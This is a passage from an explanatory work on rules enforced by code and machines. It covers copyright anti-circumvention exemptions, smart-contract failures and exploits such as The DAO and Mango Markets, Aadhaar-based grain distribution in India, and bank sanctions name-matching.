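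Congress created a way to correct some of section 1201's false positives. Every three years, people can request exemptions to break particular locks for particular lawful purposes. The Copyright Office studies the requests and makes recommendations to the Librarian of Congress, who almost always follows them. Exemptions expire after three years unless the Librarian renews them.

The 2024 round began in June 2023 and took 16 months. According to Weinberg, 96 organisations and individuals took part, filing over 1,000 pages and attending three days of hearings. Of the 78 that supported exemptions, 62 had no direct financial interest in the result. They were mainly academics, charities and individuals, often with free help from law school clinics. Sixteen of the 18 opponents had a financial interest.

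Much of this effort goes into uses that would be uncontroversial without a lock. Documentary makers, for instance, often need a few seconds of a film they are discussing, which is a classic case of fair use. Weinberg traces their exemption to the first round.

| Round | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Access to films on DVD | Refused |
| 2003 | Five requests concerning DVDs | All refused |
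| 2006 | Three requests concerning films | One granted, for classroom compilations from an educational institution's own library |
| 2010 | Short clips from DVDs in new works | Exemption granted despite opposition |
| 2012 | Short clips from DVDs and Blu-ray discs | Exemption granted despite opposition |
| 2015 | Short clips from discs and digitally transmitted video | Exemption granted despite opposition |
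| 2018 | Renewal | Granted despite opposition |
| 2021 | Renewal | Granted despite opposition |
| 2024 | Renewal | Granted without opposition |

Documentary makers waited ten years for any exemption, and another 14 years for a round in which nobody opposed it. Between 2010 and 2021, more than 70 organisations, companies and individuals contributed over 1,200 pages of comments on this one exemption. That total excludes 1,565 individual comments that a campaign website collected in 2015.

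The process eventually corrected the error. Since the 2018 round, the Copyright Office has presumed that it should renew an existing exemption unless opponents give a good reason not to. Weinberg says many opponents have stopped objecting as a result. Documentary makers are in a much better position today than in 2003.

However, the process works poorly for people with nobody to represent them. In October 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office (2023) announced that it would recommend renewing every existing exemption except one, which nobody had asked to renew. This appears to have been the exemption that let disabled people modify video games to work with alternative controllers. Once an organisation missed a deadline, the ban could apply to them again without any finding that they no longer needed the exemption.

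New requests can fail the same way. In 2021 FloSports, a sports streaming company, proposed an exemption for recording livestreamed events but did not take part in the later, more formal stage. The Free Software Foundation filed a supporting comment signed by 230 people. The Copyright Office rejected the proposal because it found the description not clear enough. The Office can investigate such questions itself but generally leaves that to the people requesting the exemption.

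Some problems are outside the exemption process. In 2024 the Office refused an exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems because it considered the matter outside the scope of section 1201, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Librarian also can't allow anyone to supply the tools that an exempted person needs, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) explains. A farmer may therefore have permission to break the lock on a tractor, but a company that sold her the software to do it would be breaking the law, and presumably few farmers can write their own.

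Even a successful request for an exemption from section 1201 leaves the lock in place. The exemption gives people permission to break the lock, but it doesn't help anyone who doesn't know about it or can't break the lock. By contrast, when regulators found the fault in states' Medicaid renewal systems, they made the states fix it and restore people's insurance.

The number of petitions is a poor measure of how many lawful uses people have abandoned, because the Copyright Office mostly hears from groups that have noticed a problem and found a lawyer.

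### How often rights holders use the ban

Rights holders seldom sue people for breaking access locks. Weinberg found 34 lawsuits that included such a claim in the period before the October 2024 exemptions took effect. Only 12 closely matched the law's original purpose. Eight of those were about engineering or other business software, and four were about photographs. One company, Dassault Systèmes, brought most of the software cases. The other 22 lawsuits included disputes over video game cheats, rival bakery websites and an inheritance.

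The report gives two starting dates for this period, October 2018 and October 2021, so there were about two or four relevant lawsuits a year, depending on which is correct. In all 12, the plaintiffs also claimed ordinary copyright infringement. In the publicly resolved cases, no plaintiff won the claim about breaking a digital lock but lost the copyright claim. Weinberg concludes that the ban on breaking digital locks adds little to existing copyright law and that Congress should consider repealing it.

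This is good evidence that the ban is not often useful in court, but it doesn't settle whether the ban prevents copying, because a law that deterred everyone would produce no lawsuits. The report also leaves out the ban on supplying tools, so it would not have counted RealDVD. That ban probably matters more to rights holders because it lets them sue one seller instead of thousands of customers. Weinberg also has a stake in the debate, as a regular petitioner for the 3D printer exemption.

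The report's more modest proposals seem easier to defend. Congress could make breaking a lock unlawful only when it leads to copyright infringement. The professor would then face no claims, though the bootlegger would still face two. Or Congress could let the Copyright Office renew uncontested exemptions on its own initiative. Weinberg estimates that this would have cut participation in the 2024 round from 96 to 63. It would also have preserved the exemption for disabled players, unless somebody had objected.

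### The dispute over medical devices

Hospitals often hire independent companies to repair equipment such as MRI scanners. In 2021 the Librarian gave them an exemption that let them break the locks on medical device software for diagnosis, maintenance and repair. Two manufacturers' associations, AdvaMed and MITA, sued in 2022, and the Librarian renewed the exemption in 2024 while the case continued.

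The manufacturers say that the exemption endangers patients and lets other companies profit from their software. AdvaMed called the repairers "unauthorized and unregulated", and MITA (2024) objected to their commercial exploitation of copyrighted software. The safety concern is reasonable, since a repairer who misunderstands a scanner's software might leave it unsafe to use. But in 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates these devices, reported that it had too little evidence to conclude that servicing posed a widespread danger. It found that many independent repairers, like many manufacturers, did safe and effective work.

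Repairers say that the locks cost hospitals money and keep equipment out of use. Trimedx, a service company, told the Copyright Office that it couldn't get the software keys it needed for a repair. Trimedx said this forced a choice between paying the manufacturer's inflated prices and leaving the device broken (Gayed, 2026, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*).

On 1 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the exemption in *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (full opinion at Law.co, 2026). The judges weighed the four factors that decide fair use: the purpose of the use, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. They accepted that repairers used the software for a new purpose, because its original purpose was to operate the device. The software was practical rather than artistic, and repairers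 copied only what they needed. Repairers competed with manufacturers for repair work, but that did not reduce the market for the software itself.

The manufacturers mainly objected that some of the software existed specifically for repairs, so independent repairers were using it for its original purpose without paying. The court rejected this because their associations had not given the Copyright Office evidence that such software was a separate product. One association had told the Office that the software had no independent market. The ruling therefore decided only that the Librarian had acted reasonably on the evidence available, not that every independent repair is fair use.

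Manufacturers had another chance almost immediately, because the next round of exemptions had already begun. Objections to renewals were due on 28 September. Gayed reports that AdvaMed submitted sworn statements in which industry executives said that manufacturers sold repair software and documents separately and protected them with different locks. This was the kind of evidence the court had found missing.

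On 28 October the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it intended to renew all the current exemptions except the one for medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The Office will examine that exemption in full as a new request, and has not rejected it.

The Office was right to consider new evidence, and AdvaMed's could matter. If hospitals normally buy repair software separately, using it without paying looks more like ordinary infringement than the court assumed. But a manufacturer could move its repair functions into a separate product, lock it, and then argue that independent repairers are damaging the market for that product. The fair use test would then depend partly on how the company that wants to prevent the repairs chooses to package its software.

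The current exemption lasts until October 2027. Its supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence for renewing it for another three years, and its opponents have until 22 February 2027 to respond. Supporters must show that repairers will probably need the exemption for lawful work. If they fail, the ban will apply to those repairs again, even if no manufacturer has shown that a repair harmed a patient.

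## What happens when a coded rule cannot be changed?

A manufacturer that locks a hospital scanner can unlock it if a court or regulator insists, but with some smart contracts, nobody can change the code. Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain, a record of transactions kept in identical copies on many independently owned computers. They can hold money and pay it out without a bank or a judge. Most carry out private agreements rather than legal rules, but they are unusually good evidence of what happens to mistakes when designers deliberately make a program unchangeable.

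### Why nobody can simply edit the code

A developer who publishes a contract on Ethereum, a widely used blockchain for smart contracts, can't correct even a typing mistake unless the contract included a way to do so from the start or most of the network agrees to run new software. Every computer that keeps the full record stores a copy of the contract. When somebody sends the contract a request, these computers all run the same code on the same data and should all reach the same result. If one owner edits her copy, the other computers reject its results.

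The need for identical results also prevents a contract from looking up outside information. For example, a crop insurance contract that pays farmers if less than 50 mm of rain falls in a month can't check a weather website, because different computers might get different answers. Somebody has to write the rainfall figure onto the blockchain, usually through a service called a data feed or oracle. The contract then treats that figure as true. If a leaf blocks the rain gauge and the recorded figure is below 50 mm, the contract pays every insured farmer in the district, even if the month was stormy.

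### The DAO: paying before updating the balance

The DAO was an investment fund on Ethereum whose members would vote on which projects to support. It raised about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, between 30 April and 28 May 2016. That was worth around $150 million at the time, according to Brave New Coin's *SEC looks into token sales; ICOs subject to US security laws*. By late May people were worried about weaknesses in the code. On 17 June, before the fund had backed any projects, an attacker began to drain it.

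The flaw was in the rule for members who wanted to leave. The contract sent a departing member's ether before reducing her recorded balance. The attacker's account was a smart contract that requested another withdrawal whenever a payment arrived. This simplified ledger shows an attacker entitled to 100 ether.

| Step | Recorded balance | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker requests a withdrawal | 100 | 0 |
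| The contract sends 100 ether | 100 | 100 |
| The payment triggers a second request, and the contract sends 100 more | 100 | 200 |
| The requests stop, and the contract updates the balance | 0 | 200 |

The second 100 ether belonged to other members. An attacker could repeat the third step many times before letting the contract reach the fourth. Osterrieder (2025) explains that the remedy is to update the balance before sending any money, so that a second request cannot withdraw anything. Reversing the two steps would have prevented the theft, but nobody could do that once the contract was running.

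The attacker took 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund. But the withdrawal rule sent the money to a spin-off fund, where the attacker had to wait about four weeks before taking it out. The designers' waiting period gave everyone else time to debate what to do.

### Was the code the agreement?

The DAO's website told buyers that the code contained the terms of the deal and overrode any description of it in ordinary language. An open letter published in the attacker's name argued that the withdrawals followed those terms and were therefore not theft.

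The argument has some merit because people can agree to be bound by documents they haven't read, but the agreement would still get its force from contract law. Carla Reyes, Andrea Tosato and Andrew Hinkes make this point in *We Need to Stop Confusing Code for Law* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They accept that parties can agree to treat a program's output as proper performance of a contract, but not that such an agreement can override mandatory legal rules or provide the judgment that a standard such as "good faith" requires. They also point out that Lessig's phrase "code is law" did not mean that whatever software permits is lawful.

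A change to Ethereum's software, not a court ruling, recovered the ether stolen from The DAO. On 18 June, Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin proposed a software change that would have frozen the ether. Six days later, people discovered that the change would expose the network to a different attack, and its supporters abandoned it. The remaining option was a hard fork, a change that computers running the old software reject. In July, most of the network adopted a hard fork that moved the ether to a recovery account. According to the AI Incident Database, members could exchange 100 tokens for one ether, the rate at the original sale.

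Many users objected that reversing a transaction violated the basic principles of a blockchain. Some kept running the old software, and their version survives as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the diverted ether. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* credits the episode with establishing Ethereum's "social layer", the people who collectively decide the network's priorities. The code could be changed if enough people wanted to change it.

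This correction worked, since members who used the new version got their ether back. But the victims had no right to a correction, and no rule determined who should get such help in future.

### The Parity freeze

Owners of Parity wallets asked for similar help the next year and didn't get it. The company Parity made software for Ethereum, including wallets that required several people to approve a payment. To save money and space, the wallets shared one contract containing most of their rules. In November 2017 a user discovered that nobody owned the shared contract, claimed ownership, and triggered its self-destruct function. The user said it was an accident.

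Each wallet's code still directed it to a contract that no longer existed, and the wallets had no setting for choosing a replacement, so their owners couldn't pay anything out. About 514,000 ether, then worth roughly $150 million, became unusable, although nobody had taken it.

In 2018 developers proposed changing Ethereum to restore the shared contract. The case was in some ways stronger than The DAO's, because the repair would have let people use ether that everyone agreed was theirs. Opponents worried that a second rescue would make reversals routine, or that well-connected companies would get them and ordinary users wouldn't. An informal vote weighted by ether holdings went against the proposal, and the network never adopted it.

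A principle that explains both results is hard to find. The DAO held a large share of all ether, a thief was about to collect, and Ethereum was less than a year old. These facts explain well why people acted in one case and hesitated in the other, but they have little to do with whether an individual owner deserved her money back. A court can also treat similar cases differently, but it normally has to give reasons, and the loser can cite the earlier decision on appeal.

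Reversals still happen on other networks. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* links to a report that Gnosis Chain, a smaller network, used a hard fork to recover $9 million lost in a hack. A victim's chances of recovering money may therefore depend on which network she used and how easily its members can agree.

### Compound: waiting for permission to repair

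Compound, a service for lending and borrowing cryptocurrency, did have a way to change its code. Its users earned tokens called COMP, which let them vote on proposed changes. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* (2021) describes the safeguards: a review, a vote and then a compulsory delay before an approved change took effect. They were meant to stop anyone from rushing through malicious code, and to take day-to-day control away from the company that wrote the program.

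Proposal 62, which took effect on 29 September 2021, was meant to adjust how Compound divided rewards between lenders and borrowers, but it contained a bug that let some users claim far too much COMP. Voters had approved it by 729,781 votes to zero. Voting can show that people consent to a change, but it's a poor way to find a programming error unless some voters test the code.

Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, quickly confirmed the problem. But nobody could switch off the payments, and any repair had to go through the same seven-day process, as The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) reported that evening. Leshner put the maximum loss at 280,000 COMP, because the faulty contract held only a limited supply and most reward tokens were in a separate reserve.

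That limit lasted less than a week, because another 202,472.5 COMP became available from the faulty contract the following Sunday. This increased the amount at risk by 72%, and BNN Bloomberg put the total at about $160 million.

According to Compound (2021), a member proposed suspending all COMP rewards within hours of the discovery. Voters favoured this by 1,045,810 to 162,221, but the member cancelled the proposal on 6 October because it would have broken other companies' programs, which relied on claiming COMP. A more careful repair passed unanimously and took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug appeared.

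| What happened to the COMP | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Users claimed it and gave it back | 163,000 |
| Users could have claimed it but didn't | 130,000 |
| Users claimed it and still had it in mid-October | 200,000 |

At around $300 a token, the outstanding amount was worth about $60 million. A further proposal would record what each user owed but would not recover the tokens. Compound could only urge people to return them, so correcting the error depended partly on users' honesty. Users returned more than a third of the wrongly claimed COMP.

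Unlike the delay in The DAO's withdrawal rule, which slowed the thief, Compound's delay slowed the repair. Compound could have reduced the conflict by giving someone emergency power to stop payments but not to redirect them. That person could still have misused the power to interrupt everyone's rewards, and the other companies' programs would still have broken. But an interruption is usually easier to fix than a payment to an anonymous user.

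### When an exchange reversed the trades itself

A party that can change a result may have no legal right to do so. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled against a cryptocurrency exchange that had reversed trades made at absurd prices.

The trades took place in April 2017 on the exchange Quoine. B2C2, a trading company, used a program that offered to sell ether for 10 bitcoin each, instead of the normal price of about 0.04, if it could not find enough market prices. Quoine then failed to update part of its system, so ordinary offers disappeared from its market. Its software automatically bought ether for customers who had borrowed to trade, and the only offers left were B2C2's. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for roughly 3,092 bitcoin, when the normal price would have been about 12 bitcoin.

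Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. But under its terms, completed trades were irreversible, and the court held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made an obvious mistake about the price. The relevant rule required the other side to have known about the mistake, but two programs had made the deal, and neither could be said to know anything in the ordinary sense.

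The majority looked at the programmer's state of mind when he wrote B2C2's program. He had chosen the 10-bitcoin price as a precaution and hadn't expected anyone to pay it by mistake. One judge, Lord Mance, disagreed and would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on seeing the trades. Such a trader would surely have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

Lord Mance's approach seems better suited to automated systems. A programmer can't know about a mistake that will happen months later, so the majority's test will rarely let anyone undo a ridiculous result. But the majority was reasonably concerned about certainty. Customers had relied on a promise that trades were final, and an exchange that can cancel trades whenever a price looks wrong could also use that power to cancel trades it regrets.

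### Tornado Cash and the program without an owner

The US government faced a harder problem when it wanted to restrict Tornado Cash under sanctions law, because the program had no operator. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that hide where cryptocurrency came from. Users pay into a common pool and later withdraw to a different account, so an observer can't easily link the deposit to the withdrawal. Some users want privacy, but North Korean hackers also used Tornado Cash to launder stolen money.

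In 2020 Tornado Cash's developers gave up the ability to change its main contracts. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash under a 1977 law that lets the president block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. The sanctions made it unlawful for Americans to use Tornado Cash, and six users sued in *Van Loon v Department of the Treasury*.

A district court sided with the government. CLS Blue Sky Blog criticises the court for correctly describing the contracts as software but then relying on a precedent that treated smart contracts as a kind of legal contract. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the decision. It held that these unchangeable contracts weren't property because nobody could own them, control them or exclude anyone from using them. The sanctions had not stopped North Korean hackers from sending money to the contracts.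 The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

The ruling covered only the contracts that nobody could change. A developer who wants to keep a program outside this sanctions law therefore has a reason to give up control of it, including the power to repair it. The court recognised that Congress could close this gap by amending the law, but an amendment wouldn't stop the program from running.

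People who use smart contracts may remain liable even if the program has no owner. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, which CLS Blue Sky Blog also describes, the members of a venture had organised themselves only through smart contracts and expected the technology to protect them. A court treated them as ordinary business partners, which exposed each of them to liability for a $55 million hack.

### Is it fraud if the code allowed it?

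In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg used a data feed to extract about $110 million from Mango Markets, a lending and trading service built from smart contracts. He traded with himself to raise the price of Mango's token, MNGO, then borrowed against holdings whose value depended on that price.

A simplified example shows why this worked. Suppose a contract lends up to half the value of whatever a borrower puts up as security. A trader has 10 million tokens worth 4 cents each.

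| | Price in the data feed | Value of her tokens | Most she can borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she manipulates the price | $0.04 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Afterward | $0.80 | $8,000,000 | $4,000,000 |

She borrows $4 million and lets the price fall back. The contract now holds tokens worth only $400,000, so she has no reason to repay the loan. The contract applied its lending rule correctly, using a price she created.

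Jurors convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, but Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in May 2025. He vacated two, leaving the government free to consider another trial, and acquitted Eisenberg of the third, wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). One reason was that prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) reports that they relied partly on an investor in New York State who could not withdraw MNGO because of the false price.

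Wire fraud also requires a false statement about something important, and the judge found none. Mango had no terms of service, and nothing at trial showed that pressing a button marked "borrow" meant promising to repay. The platform measured the tokens' value automatically, so Eisenberg had not lied about it.

Prosecutors appealed, arguing in a December 2025 filing that the judge had ignored important evidence. Mango's user guide told borrowers they had to pay interest and keep enough security until they repaid. Prosecutors also compared Mango's software to the programs banks use to approve loans, and pointed out that people could change or pause it, as they did after Eisenberg's trades.

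The judge's ruling did not mean that everything the code allowed was lawful. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the judge treated Mango's features as relevant to what happened on Mango, but not to Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges. A smart contract can hardly set the rules for a market it only takes prices from.

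### The brothers who trapped the bots

Judge Jessica Clarke reached a similar result in November 2026 when she acquitted Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers accused of stealing $25 million in 12 seconds. The brothers targeted trading bots that watch for other people's pending purchases. A bot buys just before such a purchase, which pushes up the price, and sells right after it at a profit.

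The brothers ran validators, computers that help add new transactions to Ethereum. In April 2023 they baited the bots with attractive trades. According to prosecutors, they then used a flaw in MEV-Boost, software that most validators run, to see the bots' planned trades early and replace part of the sequence. The bots were left with tokens they could no longer sell for a worthwhile price.

A jury failed to agree on a verdict in 2025. Judge Clarke then ruled that the evidence could not support a conviction, because the brothers had made no important false statement. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) quotes her description of Ethereum as a "highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". Clarke accepted that the scheme may have frustrated the purpose of MEV-Boost's design, but found that this didn't make it fraud.

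The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that the judge expressed no view on whether the brothers' conduct was moral or whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not used. She noted that the trades did not take place on a regulated market with rules against such behaviour.

Both acquittals therefore depended heavily on the absence of rules outside the code. Terms forbidding manipulation might have changed the result in either case, though prosecutors would still have had to prove that the defendants had accepted the terms and deceived someone. Cryptocurrency lawyers who praised Clarke's decision had feared that prosecutors would invent a duty to be an "honest validator" and impose it on everyone after the fact. That's a reasonable worry, because people should be able to find out what the criminal law forbids before they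 act.

A Manhattan jury was much less receptive to a similar defence about six weeks earlier. Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports that it took about two hours to convict a Maryland man of fraud and money laundering over attacks on the exchange Uranium Finance. He had argued that he did nothing malicious with the exchange's code, according to Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*. The US Department of Justice alleged that in the first attack he used a series of deceptive transactions to withdraw far more in rewards than he was allowed.

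A French court treated an attack on the service Platypus Finance as excusable "white-hat" hacking, which exposes weaknesses so that others can fix them. Byrne's *In DeFi, code is not law* contrasts this with the American charges over Mango. Someone who finds a flaw in a smart contract still can't be sure whether exploiting it is a crime.

### Who should hold the key?

Many developers avoid these problems by including an administrator key, a credential that lets its holder pause a contract or change its rules. Since nobody can edit the original code, they usually divide the program in two. Users send requests to a contract called a proxy, which holds the money and forwards each request to a second contract containing the rules. To repair the program, the key holder publishes a corrected second contract and directs the proxy to it. With this design, the owners of Parity's wallets could have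 replaced the contract that the user destroyed.

The same key could also let its holder direct the proxy to a contract that sends her all the money. Even if she is honest, a thief might steal her key or trick her into using it. In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, after tampering with a web page that its staff used to approve payments. The staff thought they were approving a routine transfer, but they replaced the contract that controlled Bybit's wallet with one the attackers had written.

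The research company Chainalysis counted $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency thefts in 2025, a large part of it from Bybit. This total includes thefts through stolen keys and deceived staff as well as faulty code, so it doesn't show how much people have lost because programs couldn't be changed. It does suggest that giving someone a key to change each contract wouldn't solve the problem, because attackers already steal a great deal of money through people who hold keys.

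Few contracts have an upgrade mechanism. A 2024 study by Ilham Qasse and colleagues examined more than 44 million Ethereum contracts and found that about 3% had upgrade features. Developers had upgraded only 0.34%. These percentages count an abandoned experiment the same as a service holding billions of dollars, so they are a poor guide to how much money the holder of an upgrade key could reach.

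Defenders of unchangeable code think its users are getting what they asked for. Byrne estimates that hundreds of millions of people have agreed to use systems without administrator keys, including Bitcoin. Byrne argues that what Lessig called law on ordinary websites was really the "non-appealable realm of discretion" that owners have over their servers. A contract without an administrator key removes that discretion. A lender can't change the terms after a customer has deposited her savings, and a government can't order an operator to freeze a dissident's account if there's no operator.

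This argument is strong when users understand the risk and can choose something else. They may also be able to move their money from a flawed contract to a newer one, unless the flaw has trapped it. But many users can't read the code, and the members of The DAO who accepted refunds evidently wanted an exception once the attacker had their money.

Nobody chooses to be governed by a country's benefits system in the way that they choose a cryptocurrency wallet, so consent is a much weaker justification for an unchangeable legal rule. Legislatures also change the law often. Australia's system for penalising jobseekers kept cancelling payments after the law had changed, even though officials were free to reprogram it. Whoever builds a legal rule into a system therefore needs a way to change it, including in chips that people already own, and must prevent others from stealing that power and its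 holders from misusing it.

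## What happens when identity and payment systems enforce rules?

About 800 million people in India can get cheap or free grain from the government, and most of them collect it by putting a finger on a scanner. The scanner checks the fingerprint against Aadhaar, a national identity system that gives each resident a 12-digit number and stores their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. The government introduced the check to stop people from collecting grain in somebody else's name, but it has also kept grain from people who were entitled to it and had no other system to turn to.

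### Where the fingerprint check fails

Each household has a ration card that lists its members. An official must link at least one member's Aadhaar number to the card before anyone can use the fingerprint check. At the shop, the dealer enters the card number into a machine and the customer scans a finger. The machine sends the print over the mobile network to a central database, which compares it with the prints stored under that person's number and reports whether it matches. Normally the dealer can record a sale only if the print matches.

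Nobody may have created the link, or a clerk may have mistyped a digit when creating it. Scanning again fixes neither problem. The network may be down in villages with poor coverage, so a customer can walk an hour to the shop and go home with nothing. The scan can also fail because age and manual labour wear down fingerprints.

Small failure rates add up when a transaction depends on more than one system. If the network works on 95% of visits and the scanner accepts a customer's fingerprint on 90%, about one visit in seven fails. Real failures are less evenly spread across customers. A household with four linked members can send someone else if the grandmother's prints are worn, while a widow with worn prints who lives alone may fail every month. The average failure rate can look tolerable even if the check excludes a few people almost completely.

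In the eastern Indian state of Jharkhand, the fallback was to text the customer a one-time password. But that required a phone number on file and a working network, so it did little for the people most likely to need it.

### What the Jharkhand trial found

In 2016 Jharkhand's government let the economists Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar randomise when 132 sub-districts, with about 15 million ration recipients, began to require the fingerprint check. The check started early in 87 of them, and the other 45 served as a comparison group. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2025), they compare what the roughly 3,800 households they surveyed had received with what the government had sent to the shops. The difference, called leakage, is grain that disappeared on the way, often because somebody sold it on the open market.

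The identity check alone didn't measurably reduce leakage. The average household received about as much grain as before and spent slightly more time and money getting it. But households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about 10% of their benefits.

The lack of any effect on leakage is less surprising given how dealers steal. Suppose a family is entitled to 25 kg of rice. The mother scans her finger, and the dealer records a sale of 25 kg but gives her 23. The system correctly confirms her identity but doesn't measure how much rice she receives. A fingerprint check can stop a dealer from inventing customers, but apparently most of the missing grain in Jharkhand was not lost that way.

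Leakage fell later, when the state began using the machines' records to calculate how much grain each shop should still have had in stock. From July 2017 it subtracted that amount from the shop's deliveries. If a shop had received 10,000 kg a month for ten months and recorded sales of 9,000 kg a month, the state assumed that 10,000 kg remained and could send nothing the next month.

This made theft much harder, because a dealer could no longer keep the unrecorded grain and expect a full delivery. But if he had already sold it, his customers went without. They also went without if he had honestly given unrecorded grain to people whose scans had failed. Leakage fell sharply, and so did the amount of grain that households received. The state suspended the policy within months, after complaints.

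In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and colleagues argue that the researchers' summaries of these findings gave the impression of experimental evidence that leakage had fallen, when the study had none. They are right that the evidence is not experimental. The cut in deliveries applied to both groups of sub-districts, so the evidence for its effect is a comparison over time. The sudden change after July 2017 still makes it likely that the new delivery policy caused most of the fall.

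Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. That figure covers the whole package, so it can't all be attributed to fingerprint scanners. A state could also have improved its stock records with less harm to recipients, for instance by writing off the missing grain and starting every shop from zero. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar list building in safeguards as the first of five suggestions for such programmes in a review that also covers their smartcard trial in Andhra Pradesh.

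Governments can easily mistake wrongful exclusion for success. Jharkhand's government said it had removed nearly 300,000 people from its pension lists, and newspapers and broadcasters cited such figures as proof of what Aadhaar could do. But a count of deleted names includes real pensioners as well as fake ones, and the state refused to publish the list, so outsiders couldn't tell how many of each there were. Researchers got the names for one town from its local administration and visited people in December 2017. The Wire's *In Jharkhand’s Kunti, Mandatory Aadhaar for Pension Has Excluded the Most Vulnerable* describes their survey, which was too small to establish the error rate for the state.

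### How a bank decides that two names match

Banks have to identify people with much less information than a fingerprint provides. Sanctions forbid them from handling money for particular people and organisations, whose names governments publish in lists. A bank's software compares those names, and sometimes addresses, with the ones on each payment. Exact comparison would miss too many matches because people abbreviate, misspell and transliterate names, so banks use "fuzzy" matching, which scores how similar two names are and raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold.

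One common method counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into the other. Dividing that number by the length of the longer name gives the share that differs. The table applies this to two pairs of names from Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*

| Name on the list | Name on the payment | Same organisation? | Changes needed | Similarity |
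|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPC International | NVC International | No | 1 in 17 characters | 94% |
| Havin Bank Limited | Havin Bank Ltd | Yes | 4 in 18 characters | 78% |

A bank with an 80% threshold would stop the innocent company and let the sanctioned bank's payment through. To catch that payment, the bank would have to lower the threshold, which would also stop more innocent companies. Real systems handle this example better because they treat "Ltd" and "Limited" as the same word, but nobody can list every variation in advance.

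Most payment screening alerts are false. European payment companies reported in 2022 that they flagged between 0.4% and 9.4% of cross-border instant payments in euros, and that as many as 99.8% of those alerts were wrong. At that rate, bank employees clear an average of 499 lawful payments for every one they find that the law forbids. This is partly because, as with upload filters, real targets are rare among the people screened.

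Allen and Hatfield, who work at the US Federal Reserve, found that on average language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy matching method and detected 11% more true matches. The models were also more than 10,000 times slower, so Allen and Hatfield suggest using fuzzy matching to handle easy cases and sending only doubtful ones to a model. This cut the running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy.

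The test was narrower than a bank's real task. It used organisations and street addresses from ten countries, and left out the names of individuals because the sanctions lists contain so many phonetic spellings of them. The study therefore doesn't show how the models would handle a name like Mohammed, which is one of the hardest to match because it has dozens of spellings in the Latin alphabet. Half of the test pairs were true matches, whereas almost no real payments are. If 998 of 1,000 alerts are false and a model removes 92% of the false ones, about 80 remain alongside the two real ones, so 98% of the alerts left are wrong. Removing the others would still save bank staff most of their work and spare many customers a delay.

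### Why a bank turns away lawful customers

Even with better matching, a bank usually risks more by paying a sanctioned person than by refusing a lawful customer's payment. A regulator can fine the bank for paying a sanctioned person, and under American law the bank may be liable even if it didn't know whom it was paying. A lawful customer whose payment is refused can usually do little except complain or leave.

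Suppose a charity's account earns a bank $500 a year. The charity's payments to a clinic in a war zone set off ten alerts a year, and each costs $80 to review. The bank loses $300 a year on the account even if every payment is lawful. A 1 in 100,000 chance each year of missing a sanctioned recipient and paying a $50 million fine would add an expected cost of $500. Closing the account would then save the bank $800 a year. The bank's calculation leaves out the harm to the clinic, which may run out of medicine without the payments.

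The US Treasury calls this de-risking when banks do it to whole categories of customers without assessing them individually. Its strategy focuses on small and medium-sized money transfer businesses, charities working in high-risk countries and foreign banks with few transactions, according to Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy*. The law firm Perkins Coie says embassies and independent cash machine operators have also had trouble.

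Fear of fines is only part of the explanation. Thomson Reuters reports that the Treasury found profitability was the main factor in these decisions, with the cost of checking customers a key element. That fits the charity example, where the account loses money before anybody considers a fine. The finding also suggests that cheaper and more accurate checks would persuade banks to keep some customers, although regulators would still have to deal with the rest.

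An American executive order of August 2025 on "fair banking" puts some pressure on banks to keep customers. It tells regulators to act against banks that drop people for their politics, religion or lawful business activities, but it offers little help to someone whose name merely resembles a terrorist's.

### Checking the customer once a day

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) dealt with false alerts by changing what banks check. Instant payments must arrive within ten seconds, too little time for a person to investigate an alert, so banks had been rejecting flagged payments. The regulation requires banks to stop screening each instant euro payment against the EU's lists of people whose assets it has frozen, and instead to check their own customers against those lists at least once a day and immediately after the lists change.

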